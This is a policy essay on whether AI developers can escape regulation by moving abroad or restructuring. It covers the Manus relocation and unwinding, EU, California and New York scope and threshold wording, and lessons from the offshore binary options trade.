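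The first obstacle to moving a frontier AI company abroad is its chips. Under the Export Administration Regulations, taking a controlled item out of the United States counts as an export even without a sale, and the president can change what the controls cover. Smuggling wouldn't solve the problem, according to Redwood Research, because smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time and a frontier developer would need to move millions. The developer's chips also sit in data centres, where officials can easily watch them.

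Readers who replied to the essay online pointed out that a developer need not own any chips, so it could move to Europe and keep renting American data centres. The essay's answer is that a company renting from an American cloud provider is still within Washington's reach. That is a good objection to a company's plan to escape American power in general, but a company that only wants to fall outside one particular rule might accept being within that reach and keep renting.

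Another reader argued that the location of today's chips hardly matters over two years or more, because the destination of new chips will matter more by then. The essay already notes that chipmakers depend on American equipment and software, so the US government could press them to stop supplying a company that had left. This would probably work as long as no rival supply chain exists. The essay also assumes that most of the computing power frontier companies use is in the United States, though its author did not find good estimates for every company.

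The argument's main legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president freeze assets or block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president must first find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood Research expects that phrase to cover frontier AI leaving American control. A court had recently ruled against President Trump's tariffs, but Redwood Research considers that case quite different because it concerned taxes rather than a prohibition such as a freeze.

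This premise is weaker than the one about chips. An American company moving to Canada is an odd example of a threat from abroad, and its lawyers would certainly argue that. One reader doubted that export rules currently cover model weights. If they don't, copying weights abroad would be legal until the government acted. The president probably has enough power to stop a departure, but would have to issue new orders and defend them in court, and a freeze could do a lot of damage while the case went on.

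The essay's third obstacle is dependence on American businesses. A company that left illegally would lose its US bank accounts, and nearly every major international bank would refuse to deal with it for fear of losing access to the American market. Cloud providers, shippers and advisers that helped it move would also risk prosecution. One reader thought that funding alone would keep companies in the US, citing Crunchbase figures for 2025 venture capital investment of $340 billion in the US and $58 billion in Europe. But American investors can fund foreign companies unless their government stops them. Like the obstacles above, this one depends on the government wanting to use its powers.

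Redwood Research is confident that Washington would block a frontier AI developer from moving abroad. The White House called AI dominance a "national security imperative" in July 2025, both parties have supported limits on chip sales, and the government has bought a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. Redwood's essay compares such a move to the arms maker Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. Redwood expects Washington to block moves to allied countries too, since the US has pressed allies before over chip controls and sanctions on Iran.

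The same government has, however, allowed Nvidia to sell chips to China and let companies build data centres in the Middle East. The author conceded that this was some evidence of a more permissive attitude, but thought the cases differed. Chip sales earn money for American companies and make other countries rely on them, while a developer's departure would do neither. Washington can also cut off future chip sales, but would struggle to bring back a company that had gone.

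These differences make it likely that the government would stop a sudden departure by a leading developer. It is less clear that it would stop a gradual one. A new data centre in the Gulf followed by a larger research office in London would look like ordinary growth, and the government has accepted similar expansion before. The essay predicts a backlash against gradual moves too, but offers less evidence for it. A Biden administration rule would have limited such moves by requiring companies to keep at least half their computing power in the United States, but the government has since rescinded it.

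Staff can also leave without their employer. One reader cited Mistral, a French developer founded and heavily staffed by people from Meta and Google DeepMind, which hires from American labs and buys American chips with little objection from Washington. The author agreed that people could go, but argued that without the money, chips and intellectual property they would lose their old company's lead. A reader also doubted there was anywhere to go, seeing only three powers large enough to matter: the United States, China and the EU. The author thought a smaller country such as Saudi Arabia might do if it could provide the financing.

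The argument has two limits that matter more to someone drafting a rule. First, export controls do not stop a company from moving from California to Texas, and the binding American rules on frontier safety are mostly state laws. Whether such a move would help the company depends on whom the state law covers. Second, the argument applies only to the United States. British and European regulators mostly deal with developers that are already abroad, so their problem is that these developers might stop selling in their markets.

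### Threats, withheld products and the Manus case

AI developers have threatened to leave over regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a Reuters report from May 2023 in which OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if its rules were too strict, though it did not leave. The AI Act was still a draft at the time, which is when such a threat is most useful to a company and carries the least risk.

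Companies have withheld products more often than they have left. In a 2025 summary of their work, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold wrote that Meta and Apple had delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe and blamed legal uncertainty. Outsiders can't easily check that explanation, because a company with technical or commercial reasons for a delay may still prefer to blame the law. But a threat to withhold a product is believable, because the company loses only the sales in that market and can change its mind later. A threat to move the whole company out of the United States is much less believable if Redwood Research is even roughly right.

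The clearest case of an AI company that moved is Manus, which makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research and coding with little human help. Engineers at a company in Beijing built the early version, and the business set up a Singapore company around 2023, according to the timeline in Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*. In spring 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment. By mid-year Manus was moving its headquarters and most of its China-based employees to Singapore. In December, when it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, Meta announced that it was buying the company, for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion according to press reports.

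The Internet Governance Project's *Identity Engineering* (2026) attributes Manus's move to American restrictions on investment in Chinese technology companies and to the wish to use American models such as Claude. According to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026), after those investment rules took effect in January 2025, institutions worried about their exposure to China pressed the managers of the funds they invested in, and the managers told companies with Chinese origins to restructure offshore if they wanted money. Manus was not escaping AI safety rules, but its move was regulatory arbitrage because it changed where it was based so that a rule aimed at Chinese companies would restrict it less.

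China let Manus move to Singapore but blocked its sale to Meta. On 27 April 2026 China's economic planning agency, the NDRC, ordered the parties to undo the acquisition. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) calls it the first completed deal that China had reversed under its security review rules for foreign investment. Although the deal was formally an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one, Chinese law covers investment made "directly or indirectly", and the order referred to the Manus "project" without naming a company. Chambers infers that officials treated the Beijing research, the staff's move and the sale to Meta as one continuous matter. The order gave no reasons, so this is a lawyer's interpretation. The law allows no appeal.

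Manus announced its separation from Meta in August. 凤凰网科技's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026) reported that Tencent and earlier investors would buy Meta's stake for about what Meta had paid, making Tencent the largest shareholder. On 8 October Manus's parent said it had raised more than $500 million and was operating independently again, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Manus's annualized revenue had reportedly reached about $500 million by June, five times the level when Meta bought it. The company was also considering a joint venture incorporated in China as a step towards a Hong Kong listing, which will not begin before 2027.

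Manus, which had about a hundred employees, moved its headquarters abroad within months, and the Chinese government did nothing decisive until a large American company bought it. The move attracted American money but did not put Manus beyond China's reach, so q in the formula above turned out to be high. The case also weakens Redwood Research's point that a government can hardly force a company back once it has left, though reversing a sale is easier than bringing back a headquarters. Manus is a poor guide to what a frontier developer could do, because it relied on other companies' models and had few heavy assets to move.

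China has since made it harder for the next company to leave. The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade* describes new rules that let officials review a deal based on where the company's technology, intellectual property or key staff came from, even if the company is foreign on paper. Beijing has also widened travel restrictions on leading AI researchers at private firms. It has barred large firms such as ByteDance from taking American capital without approval, according to Miami Herald's *China's Meta backlash renders Manus Model 'officially dead'*. Kam (2026), in *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia's Regulatory Challenge*, writes that Singapore can attract AI firms and investment as a host country, but also takes on regulatory problems and pressure from larger powers.

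### Whether regulation drives AI development abroad

The case that strict rules drive AI developers abroad rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a March 2026 article from the United Nations University, argues that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome may move their work to a country with fewer restrictions, so that avoiding safety rules becomes a competitive advantage. It offers no data on how many have done so.

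Cryptocurrency is a closer parallel than most. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines initial coin offerings, in which a company raises money by selling digital tokens to the public. In July 2017 the US securities regulator warned in its DAO Report that such tokens could fall under securities law. Europe made no similar change at the time, and issuers could sell from almost anywhere. The paper reasons that a shift of sales from America to Europe would be a natural result, though it allows that other explanations are possible. But a token sale needs only a website, some code and a legal entity, so an issuer is much more like a binary options brand than a company that trains frontier models.

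Abiri argues the opposite, that investment flows towards regulated markets and that clear rules help companies by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research behind this view concerns environmental regulation, where one review found that the effects on competitiveness were generally small. That finding is somewhat reassuring about modest rules, but it doesn't show what would happen if a government could stop a company from releasing its main product.

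Abiri also reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If capabilities spread that quickly, a country that lost one developer could soon get similar models from another. But a strict rule in one country would then do little to contain a dangerous capability, even if no company moved.

A country's size matters too. The EU can offer access to a very large market, and the United States has the companies themselves. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) acknowledges that Britain has less of either advantage, even though Google DeepMind is based in London. A developer that disliked a British rule could withhold a model from Britain and lose fairly little.

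The evidence so far supports a narrow version of the claim. Rules have delayed some products in Europe, and investment restrictions helped push at least one agent company out of China. None of these cases shows a frontier developer moving its main operations to escape a safety rule. But the safety rules are new and mostly cheap to follow, so they are weak evidence of how developers would respond to a stricter rule.

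### Three groups of companies

Among AI companies, frontier developers look least like binary options firms. They are too large to disappear and have too much to lose, and their home government has strong reasons to keep them. They are more likely to withhold a product, train a model in a convenient jurisdiction, or arrange their subsidiaries so that a duty falls on none of them. All of these can be legal, so for frontier developers the wording of a rule matters more than the ability to find a hidden company.

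Companies that adapt or host open-weight models are harder to classify. They need chips, but can rent them from providers in many countries, subject to the rules on remote access. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists what a national regulator can require of a company that runs models for customers, including identity checks, output filters, limits on use and a way to switch the model off. It concludes that none of these measures reaches a foreign provider that does not sell in the country, or a state that runs its own models outside the commercial platforms. A private company with downloaded weights and its own servers could avoid many of the same controls, at least if nobody knew it was running the models.

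Still, many of these companies want business customers and investors, who will ask where the company is and what law it follows. Manus is roughly this kind of company, because it built its agent on other companies' models, and its need for outside money helped push it to Singapore. The best comparison from the earlier record is the licensed broker that suggested its clients switch to an offshore company in the same group. Like that broker, an AI host could keep its brand and customers and change only the company named in the contract.

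Among AI companies, small deployers of harmful applications most closely resemble the binary options trade. A nudification app, for example, needs a model, a rented server, a web address and a way to take payment. Its owner can replace each of these quickly, has no reputation to protect and may never have registered a company in the country where the victims live. This comparison is inferred from what such a business needs to run, since nobody has counted how many have moved to escape a rule.

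In one respect, these deployers are harder to stop than binary options brands were. Most of those brands rented their trading software, so a supplier such as SpotOption could cut them off. The developer of an open-weight model cannot take back a copy that a deployer has already downloaded.

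## Writing the rule so that moving or restructuring does not escape it

A frontier developer is too large to hide, so one that wants to avoid a rule will probably look for a gap in the wording. The drafter has to decide what connects a company to the territory, which companies to treat as a single company, and what the regulated product is. Broad definitions leave fewer gaps, but they cover people the rule was never meant for and make it harder for a company to know whether the rule applies to it.

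### What connects a foreign company to the rule

A government can apply its rule to a company based on where the company is registered, where it trains its models, where its customers are, or where its product has effects.

| Connection | How a company could escape | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Place of registration | Register a new company abroad | Bears little relation to where the business is run |
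| Place of training | Rent a data centre abroad and sell the model at home | Officials may struggle to prove where training took place |
| Location of customers | Turn local customers away, or pretend that they came unprompted | Misses models that a developer uses only internally |
| Effects in the territory | Very difficult | A company may not know in advance that the rule applies, and other governments may object |

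US law on binary options depended on where the customers were, so a court could penalise a foreign group such as Banc de Binary. Japan's Financial Instruments and Exchange Act works similarly, generally requiring a foreign firm to register before it solicits people in Japan. Under either law, moving to Belize made a seller harder to catch but did not give it the right to sell to customers in the country it had left.

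The EU left a wider gap with its reverse solicitation exemption for customers who approach a foreign firm unprompted. British firms lost their automatic right to sell across the EU at the end of 2020, and within two weeks ESMA warned about abuse of the exemption. ESMA's *Reminder to firms of the MiFID II rules on ‘reverse solicitation’* (2021) describes firms that used contract clauses or pop-up "I agree" boxes to make clients declare that every transaction was their own idea. ESMA replied that the exemption did not apply if the firm, or anyone acting for it, had advertised to the client in the EU, regardless of any clause or disclaimer.

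ESMA's *Guidelines On situations in which a third-country firm is deemed to solicit* (2025) set out a detailed version of this approach for crypto-assets. They treat almost any promotion as solicitation, including sports sponsorship, a paid influencer's posts and, in many cases, a website in an EU language that the firm has no other reason to use. If a client asks to buy one token, the firm may mention similar tokens at the time but cannot advertise them to that client a month later. Firms should record who made the first approach. A firm that does not want EU customers can block EU internet addresses and keep its app out of EU app stores.

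The guidelines also address the CFD brokers' method of steering clients to an offshore company in the same group. A licensed EU company should not redirect its customers to a foreign firm's crypto services, whether or not the two belong to the same group.

ESMA gives no figures on whether abuse has fallen. But settling what "own exclusive initiative" means took years of guidance, which is a good reason not to copy the phrase into an AI law. People usually find a chatbot without a call from a salesperson, so an exemption for customers who approach the company themselves could cover most of the market. A simpler test is whether the company supplies its model to people in the territory.

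The EU AI Act applies roughly that test. Its *Article 2 Scope* covers anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are established. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of placing a model on the market, such as offering it as a download, through a cloud service or inside a phone app.

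A developer might try to stay outside the Act by supplying its model only to a company abroad, which builds it into a product sold in Europe. The guidelines treat the model as being on the EU market once the product is, and the original developer as its provider. The developer can avoid this by clearly ruling out use in the EU, but the duties then pass to the company that built the product, which may be a small firm that knows little about how the model was made. A contract clause therefore has more effect here than under ESMA's rules on solicitation.

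Article 2 goes further for AI systems, meaning finished products built around a model. It covers foreign providers and deployers whose systems produce output used in the EU, even if the system never enters the EU market. The European Commission's *Recital 22* page gives the example of an EU company that contracts work out to a company abroad. Without this provision, a Dutch employer could avoid the rules by sending job applications abroad, having a high-risk system rank them there, and receiving only the ranking. The recital, which explains the law but is not binding, refers to output "intended" for use in the EU. Article 2 omits that word, so it is unclear whether the law applies to a foreign company if a customer forwards its output to the EU without telling it.

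The Act generally excludes research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market. A developer could train a model in France, sell it only outside the EU, and probably have no obligations under the rules for general-purpose models. Israel's early rules on binary options left a similar gap for companies that sold only abroad.

### A move from California to Texas

Whether a move to Texas would free a developer from another state's safety law depends on how that state drafted it.

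The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier developer by what it has trained, and has no clause on where the training happened or where the users are. A company that moves from San Francisco to Austin still meets the definition. But courts usually presume that a state's law does not apply to conduct wholly outside the state, and the US Constitution limits how far one state can regulate business in another. A developer would therefore have a strong defence if it had no staff, computers or users in California, and a much weaker one if it moved its headquarters but kept its Californian customers.

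The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Deploying means making a model available to a third party, so the law would apply to a developer in Texas with customers in Manhattan. To escape the law, the developer would have to stop training, selling and running its models in New York, which means giving up that market.

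New York's wording leaves a gap for internal use. Suppose a developer trains a model in Texas and uses it only inside the company, to write code or run experiments. None of that happens in New York, so the RAISE Act would not apply. California's definition would still cover this developer, because it depends on training alone, and SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally. California's broad wording is better for risks that arise before release, but harder to defend in court when the company is outside California.

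The RAISE Act also requires each large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement must give every name under which the developer does business, and a privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes. A register of such statements would have helped binary options regulators match brands to companies. A dishonest company could still lie in its statement, but concealing an owner would be a separate violation.

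### Which companies count as one

SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer". A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries.

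Suppose one subsidiary of a group trains a frontier model and earns $40 million a year by licensing it, while another sells access to the public and earns $700 million. If the law applied to each company separately, the group would contain no large frontier developer. The model subsidiary would be a frontier developer, but its revenue would be far below the $500 million threshold. The sales subsidiary would be above the threshold but would not count as a frontier developer, because it has trained no models.

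With affiliates included, the total is $740 million and the model subsidiary becomes a large frontier developer. That total may count the $40 million licence fee twice, if the sales subsidiary pays it out of its own revenue. This doesn't change the result here, because $700 million is also above the threshold. But if the sales subsidiary earned $480 million, the total would be $520 million with the fee and $480 million without it. The definition refers to revenue that the companies "collectively had" and does not explain how to treat payments between them. A drafter could settle this in one sentence by requiring consolidated accounts, which leave out payments within a group.

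Lowering the threshold would not remove the need for aggregation. According to the California State Assembly's bill analysis, *SB 53*, legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. Even at $100 million, the model subsidiary, counted alone, would have fallen below the threshold.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer in California to report critical safety incidents, but its civil penalties apply only to large developers. Without aggregation, the group in the example would escape both the requirement to publish a safety framework and the penalties for ignoring its remaining duties.

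The weak point is the word "control", which neither law defines. The group could sell its sales subsidiary to outside investors, who would then pay $40 million a year for the model. If the sale were genuine, the developer would have only $40 million in revenue and no affiliate's revenue to add. But that would be a poor bargain for its owners, who would have given up control of a $700 million business to avoid the cost of a published framework and some reports. If they kept control through a side agreement, the word "indirectly" should still make the two companies affiliates, although a regulator would have to find the agreement. Some American chip controls use ownership percentages instead, which are easier to check but also easier to stay just below.

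Another objection is that revenue is a poor measure of risk. The newsletter post *More on SB 53* points out that the test counts a company's whole revenue, not just its revenue from AI. A large manufacturer that trained one frontier model would qualify, while a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and few sales would not. Counting all revenue prevents arguments about which sales are AI sales, but covering the start-up would require a test based on spending.

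### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose such a test in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Their sample text covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. A covered company would have duties concerning both its activities as a whole and its individual models.

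They argue partly that some of the danger lies outside any single model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method, hire someone who sabotages its systems, or quietly abolish an internal safety committee. Two models might also be riskier together than apart, for example if one is a capable agent and the other contains knowledge about biological weapons. A rule that applies only to models above a certain size could miss all of these risks.

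Ball and Ramakrishnan also want to avoid deciding what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models, and a rule that applies to each "new" one gives them a reason to call every release an update. A company-wide rule could instead require regular reports on any major new capability, whichever model it appears in. They compare AI with banking, where a failure in a firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, and contrast it with medicines, which change little once they leave the factory.

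A group could avoid a spending test by dividing its spending between companies. If it spends $1.8 billion, it could put $900 million in each of two companies, and neither would reach a $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this. In "veil piercing", a court holds owners responsible for what their company did, and American labour law can treat several related companies as a single employer. They add that a bad-faith split would be easy to spot because so few companies work at the frontier.

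They are probably right that people would notice a split, but a regulator would still have to win the case. The CFTC had to argue in court that Jason Scharf's companies were a "common enterprise". A frontier developer would be easier to find than Scharf, but it would also have better lawyers. Their sample text doesn't mention affiliates, although they say elsewhere that closely related companies may need to count together. Adding SB 53's wording on affiliates would let a regulator count the two halves together without first persuading a judge to disregard their legal separation.

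A harder objection is that a spending test covers only the leading developers. If developers far behind the frontier can build models that help people make biological weapons, a rule for companies spending $1 billion will miss them. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for the rest of the market. They still think the leading companies need rules of their own, because new risks are likely to appear first at those companies.

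SB 53 and the RAISE Act are already partly entity-based. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a sufficiently large model, but many of its duties then concern its procedures. New York moved further in this direction in 2026 by replacing a compute-based definition of a large developer with the $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

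### What counts as the product

Binary options sellers could rename their product as easily as their companies, so a ban on contracts called "binary options" would not have stopped them. The European bans instead define the contract by how it pays out, so ESMA could apply them to a product that became popular years later.

That product is the event contract, which is sold on prediction markets and pays a fixed sum or nothing, depending on the answer to a yes-or-no question about the future. In July, ESMA (2026) reminded firms that event contracts that are financial instruments fall under the national binary options bans, so firms may not sell them to retail clients. According to A&O Shearman's *ESMA statement on application of national product intervention measures on binary options* (2026), whether the bans apply depends on the product's characteristics, not its commercial name.

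Under EU law, an event contract is a financial instrument only if its subject is on a list. A bet on next month's inflation rate would probably qualify, because the list includes official economic statistics. A bet on a football match probably would not, though it may fall under national gambling law. Two contracts with identical payouts can therefore face different rules because they concern different events, which gives sellers a reason to choose the subject carefully. ESMA's approach still covers a product that has been renamed, but sellers may be able to escape it by changing what the bet is about.

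US law regulates where binary options are sold. Retail customers may buy them, including some event contracts, on an exchange registered with the CFTC. An exchange matches buyers with sellers and charges fees, so it can make money without betting against its customers. The rule gives honest sellers a legal route and makes illegal sales easier to define. But unlike a ban, it does not protect customers from a poor bet, because the average customer still loses after fees.

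### How a compute threshold can miss a capable model

AI laws are harder to write, because no short description identifies a dangerous model as well as "pays a fixed sum or nothing" identifies a binary option. Most use a compute threshold, which is the number of arithmetical operations used in training above which a legal duty applies. California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶ operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations matches the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties.

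Computation is only a proxy for capability, and a proxy can stop working. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, gives an American example. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 imposed royalties on digital recording devices, but its definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When music players began copying files from computers, a court held that the Act did not cover the players, and acknowledged that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

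Something similar has already happened with compute thresholds. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The small model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. A few months later o3-mini matched o1 in both subjects. These models perform better when they use more computation to reason before answering, and training thresholds don't count that computation. The same problem arises if a developer runs dozens of small models as a team.

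Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the EU threshold might miss reasoning models unless officials interpreted "cumulative" training compute quite broadly. The concern arose from the shift from pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, to later training that teaches it to reason. The current texts address much of this concern. SB 53 expressly includes reinforcement learning, the method behind much of this later training. The Commission's guidelines count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including the compute used to generate private training data that the developer then discards.

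The guidelines still leave a gap for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The developer need not count the computation that went into the large model. It could therefore use 10²⁶ operations to train a model it never releases, then sell a smaller copy that falls below the threshold. The copy would be weaker than the original, but perhaps only slightly.

Thresholds also become too broad with time. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, and the rule begins to cover models well behind the frontier. Someone therefore needs the power to adjust the threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can change the AI Act's threshold and can designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. California legislators removed a provision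 that would have let the Attorney General adjust the state's definitions. Instead, a state department must recommend changes each year, starting by January 2027, and any change needs a new law.

### One model, two companies

Most of these laws are written as if one company trains a model from start to finish. Suppose one company trains a model with 8×10²⁵ operations and publishes the weights. A second company then trains it further with 4×10²⁵ operations and releases the result. The total, 1.2×10²⁶, is above every threshold mentioned so far.

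| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Is the final model above it? | Yes, if both companies' training counts | Yes, if both companies' training counts | Yes |
| First company | Not a frontier developer | Not a frontier developer alone | Provider of the original model, if it reached the EU market |
| Second company | Unclear | Unclear, but clearer if the two act together | Provider of the modified model, if it places that model on the EU market |

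In California, the final model appears to be a frontier model, because SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also treats the total as cumulative. It is much less clear that the model has a frontier developer, which the law defines as a person who trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The first company used 8×10²⁵ operations and the second used 4×10²⁵, so neither reached the threshold of 10²⁶ on its own.

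A court could decide that the second company takes over the first company's total, because the rule on counting refers to a preceding model. That would fit the law's purpose, but "the person has used" does not easily describe work that somebody else did and paid for. On the narrower reading, the model would count as a frontier model under California law without anyone counting as its frontier developer.

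A single corporate group could also use this gap. SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue together but has no matching rule for their training. Two subsidiaries could divide the work as in the example, and each could argue that it was not a frontier developer, however much the group earned. New York's definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which should cover subsidiaries that follow a common plan. It would not cover two unrelated parties, one of which downloaded the other's model.

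The EU's answer is clearer. The first company used eight times the threshold, so its model is presumed to pose systemic risk as soon as the Act applies to it. Under the Commission's one-third test, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. The second company used 4×10²⁵, half of the original 8×10²⁵, so it becomes a provider with systemic-risk duties of its own, though it has to document only its changes to the model.

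If the second company could not find out or estimate how much computation the original took, it would instead compare its own computation with a third of the 10²⁵ threshold, or about 3.3×10²⁴. It used twelve times that amount. A developer therefore gains nothing by keeping the original figure secret.

The one-third test also has a gap. If the second company had used 2.5×10²⁵ operations, it would have stayed below a third while using two and a half times the EU's threshold for a whole model. Several companies could each add a little less than a third in turn, and the last version might be far more capable than the first without any of them becoming a provider. The Commission calls the test indicative, and in principle a company becomes a provider if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court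 of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, included a separate rule for modifiers. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, *SB 1047*, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10²⁵ operations would have produced another covered model. The second company's 4×10²⁵ operations would have met that threshold, but the rule would not have applied because the original model, at 8×10²⁵, was not covered.

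California counts all the training that went into the final model but may leave nobody responsible for it, while the EU holds a company responsible but can ignore a long series of smaller changes. A better rule would count all the training, whoever did it, and put the duty on any company that contributed more than a set share or amount. Without that minimum, a student who fine-tuned a frontier model on a rented chip would count as a frontier developer.

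### General anti-avoidance clauses

Companies will think of arrangements that a legislature did not anticipate, however carefully it drafts these definitions. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) classifies ways firms might comply with the wording of the AI Act while defeating its purpose.

Tax law addresses this with a general anti-avoidance rule. A 2016 EU directive requires member states to ignore arrangements that are not genuine and whose main purposes include gaining a tax advantage contrary to the aim of the law. An AI law could similarly let a regulator treat several companies as one developer if they divided a training run mainly to stay below a threshold, even if the drafter had not foreseen that particular division.

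Such a clause works best when an arrangement has no other sensible explanation. Two subsidiaries with the same managers and data centre, each doing part of one training run, would have trouble giving a business reason for the split. A company that planned a run of 1.1×10²⁶ operations and cut it to 9.9×10²⁵ is a harder case. It may have acted only to avoid the law, but thresholds also encourage companies to build smaller models. The clause would not help with two unconnected companies, because the second one had no plan to avoid anything. The definition itself has to cover that case.

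An anti-avoidance clause makes a law less certain. LawAI compares a sign that sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour with one that tells people to drive safely. The speed limit is a crude measure of safety, but every driver knows how to obey it and every police officer can check. An anti-avoidance clause makes a law more like the second sign, because a developer might have to guess, before training begins, how an official will later judge its motives. The best evidence of those motives will be in the company's own emails. SB 53 directs the officials who review its definitions to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that it is covered and whether outsiders can verify it, and a test of purpose does badly on both counts.

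A legislature can reduce this burden by letting a company ask for a binding ruling before it restructures. It can also let the regulator impose the ordinary duties from the date of its decision, and reserve fines for companies that hid the facts or ignored a ruling. A narrower clause in ESMA's binary options ban prohibited knowingly taking part in attempts to get round the ban. That protects a company that made an honest mistake about the law, but the regulator has to prove what the company knew.

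## Acting in the country the company operates from

The government of the country where a company has its offices is usually best placed to enforce rules against it, because it can inspect the offices, question the staff and withdraw the company's licence. Israel, Cyprus and Australia all had binary options firms that sold mostly to foreigners, and each country used these powers differently.

### The licensing gap

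IOSCO found that some countries required a licence only from firms that sold to their own residents. In such a country, a firm that sold only abroad had no supervisor at home. Its customers' regulators might have had a law against the sale, but they couldn't reach the firm to enforce it.

IOSCO's remedy was to require a licence from any firm that is physically based in a country and operates from it, wherever its customers live. The home regulator could then set minimum standards, inspect the firm and punish misconduct. Licensed firms also have to keep records, which can be crucial to an investigation. IOSCO expected home supervision to deter illegal sales abroad and so reduce foreign regulators' work, although it offered no figures to support this. Most of its members already had such a rule, but a firm could avoid it by operating from a country that didn't.

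IOSCO also suggested two alternatives. A country could license firms to serve local customers and forbid them to deal with foreigners, or it could refuse a licence to any firm that wanted only foreign customers. Refusing a licence works only where it is illegal to serve foreign customers without one.

### Israel's two bans

Israel stopped sales to its own residents in March 2016, but took another 19 months to ban sales to foreigners.

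The government's first plan for the second ban covered much more than binary options. *New Israeli Law Will Ban Marketing of Binary Options Abroad* (Magen, 2017) reports that a February 2017 draft would have stopped licensed foreign exchange brokers from taking clients in any country where they did not hold a licence. Israel Hayom's *Israel moves to ban controversial binary options industry* describes a similar requirement for any trading platform that sold abroad, whatever the product. Under that rule, an Israeli firm that broke another country's licensing law would also have broken Israeli law.

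Jewish News' *Israel bans a decade-long binary options scam* reports that heavy pressure from the industry and its lobbyists failed to stop Israel's law but narrowed it to binary options. The lobbyists' main argument was jobs, and in August 2017 representatives of Yukom told a parliamentary committee that the bill would harm high-tech employment. A month later the FBI arrested Lee Elbaz, who had been Yukom's chief executive, at a New York airport. Globes reports that the arrest made passing the bill more urgent.

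Finance Magnates estimated that a total ban on binary options and foreign exchange trading would put about 3,000 Israelis out of work and close around 50 brokers and eight technology firms. It estimated the foreign exchange brokers' taxes and direct spending in Israel at about $750 million. It admitted a "fundamental flaw" in its model, which assumed that every broker paid the full 26.5% corporate tax. The estimates also don't account for staff who would find other work.

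The industry made a better argument in a petition to Israel's Supreme Court, which Finance Magnates also reported. It said that Israeli companies could legally supply technology to gambling businesses around the world, with the state's support. If binary options were gambling, as the ISA had said, it was odd to forbid their export. Many of the firms were accused of fraud, but that is a reason to prosecute fraud as much as to ban the product.

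The government had helped the industry to export. Between 2014 and 2016 it gave SpotOption about $270,000 in grants to expand into China, and payments continued after the domestic ban, according to Kingsmen International Group's *Israeli-based binary options platform charged with $100m fraud in the U.S* (2021). The sum was small for a company of SpotOption's size, but it meant that one part of the government was funding foreign sales while another was preparing to outlaw them.

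Many firms moved work out of Israel without waiting for the law. In early 2017 anyoption, a large provider with a Cypriot licence, closed its Israeli call centre and laid off about 80 people. A source at the company said it was moving its call centres abroad, according to Finance Magnates' *anyoption Closes Israeli Call Center, Lays Off Dozens of Employees*. SpotOption gave more work to its branches in Hong Kong, Singapore and London, as Golovtchenko reported in March. Its competitor TechFinancials shrank its Israeli office and moved jobs abroad, according to LeapRate's *TechFinancials downsizes Israel Binary Options office, moves jobs to Cyprus and Ukraine*.

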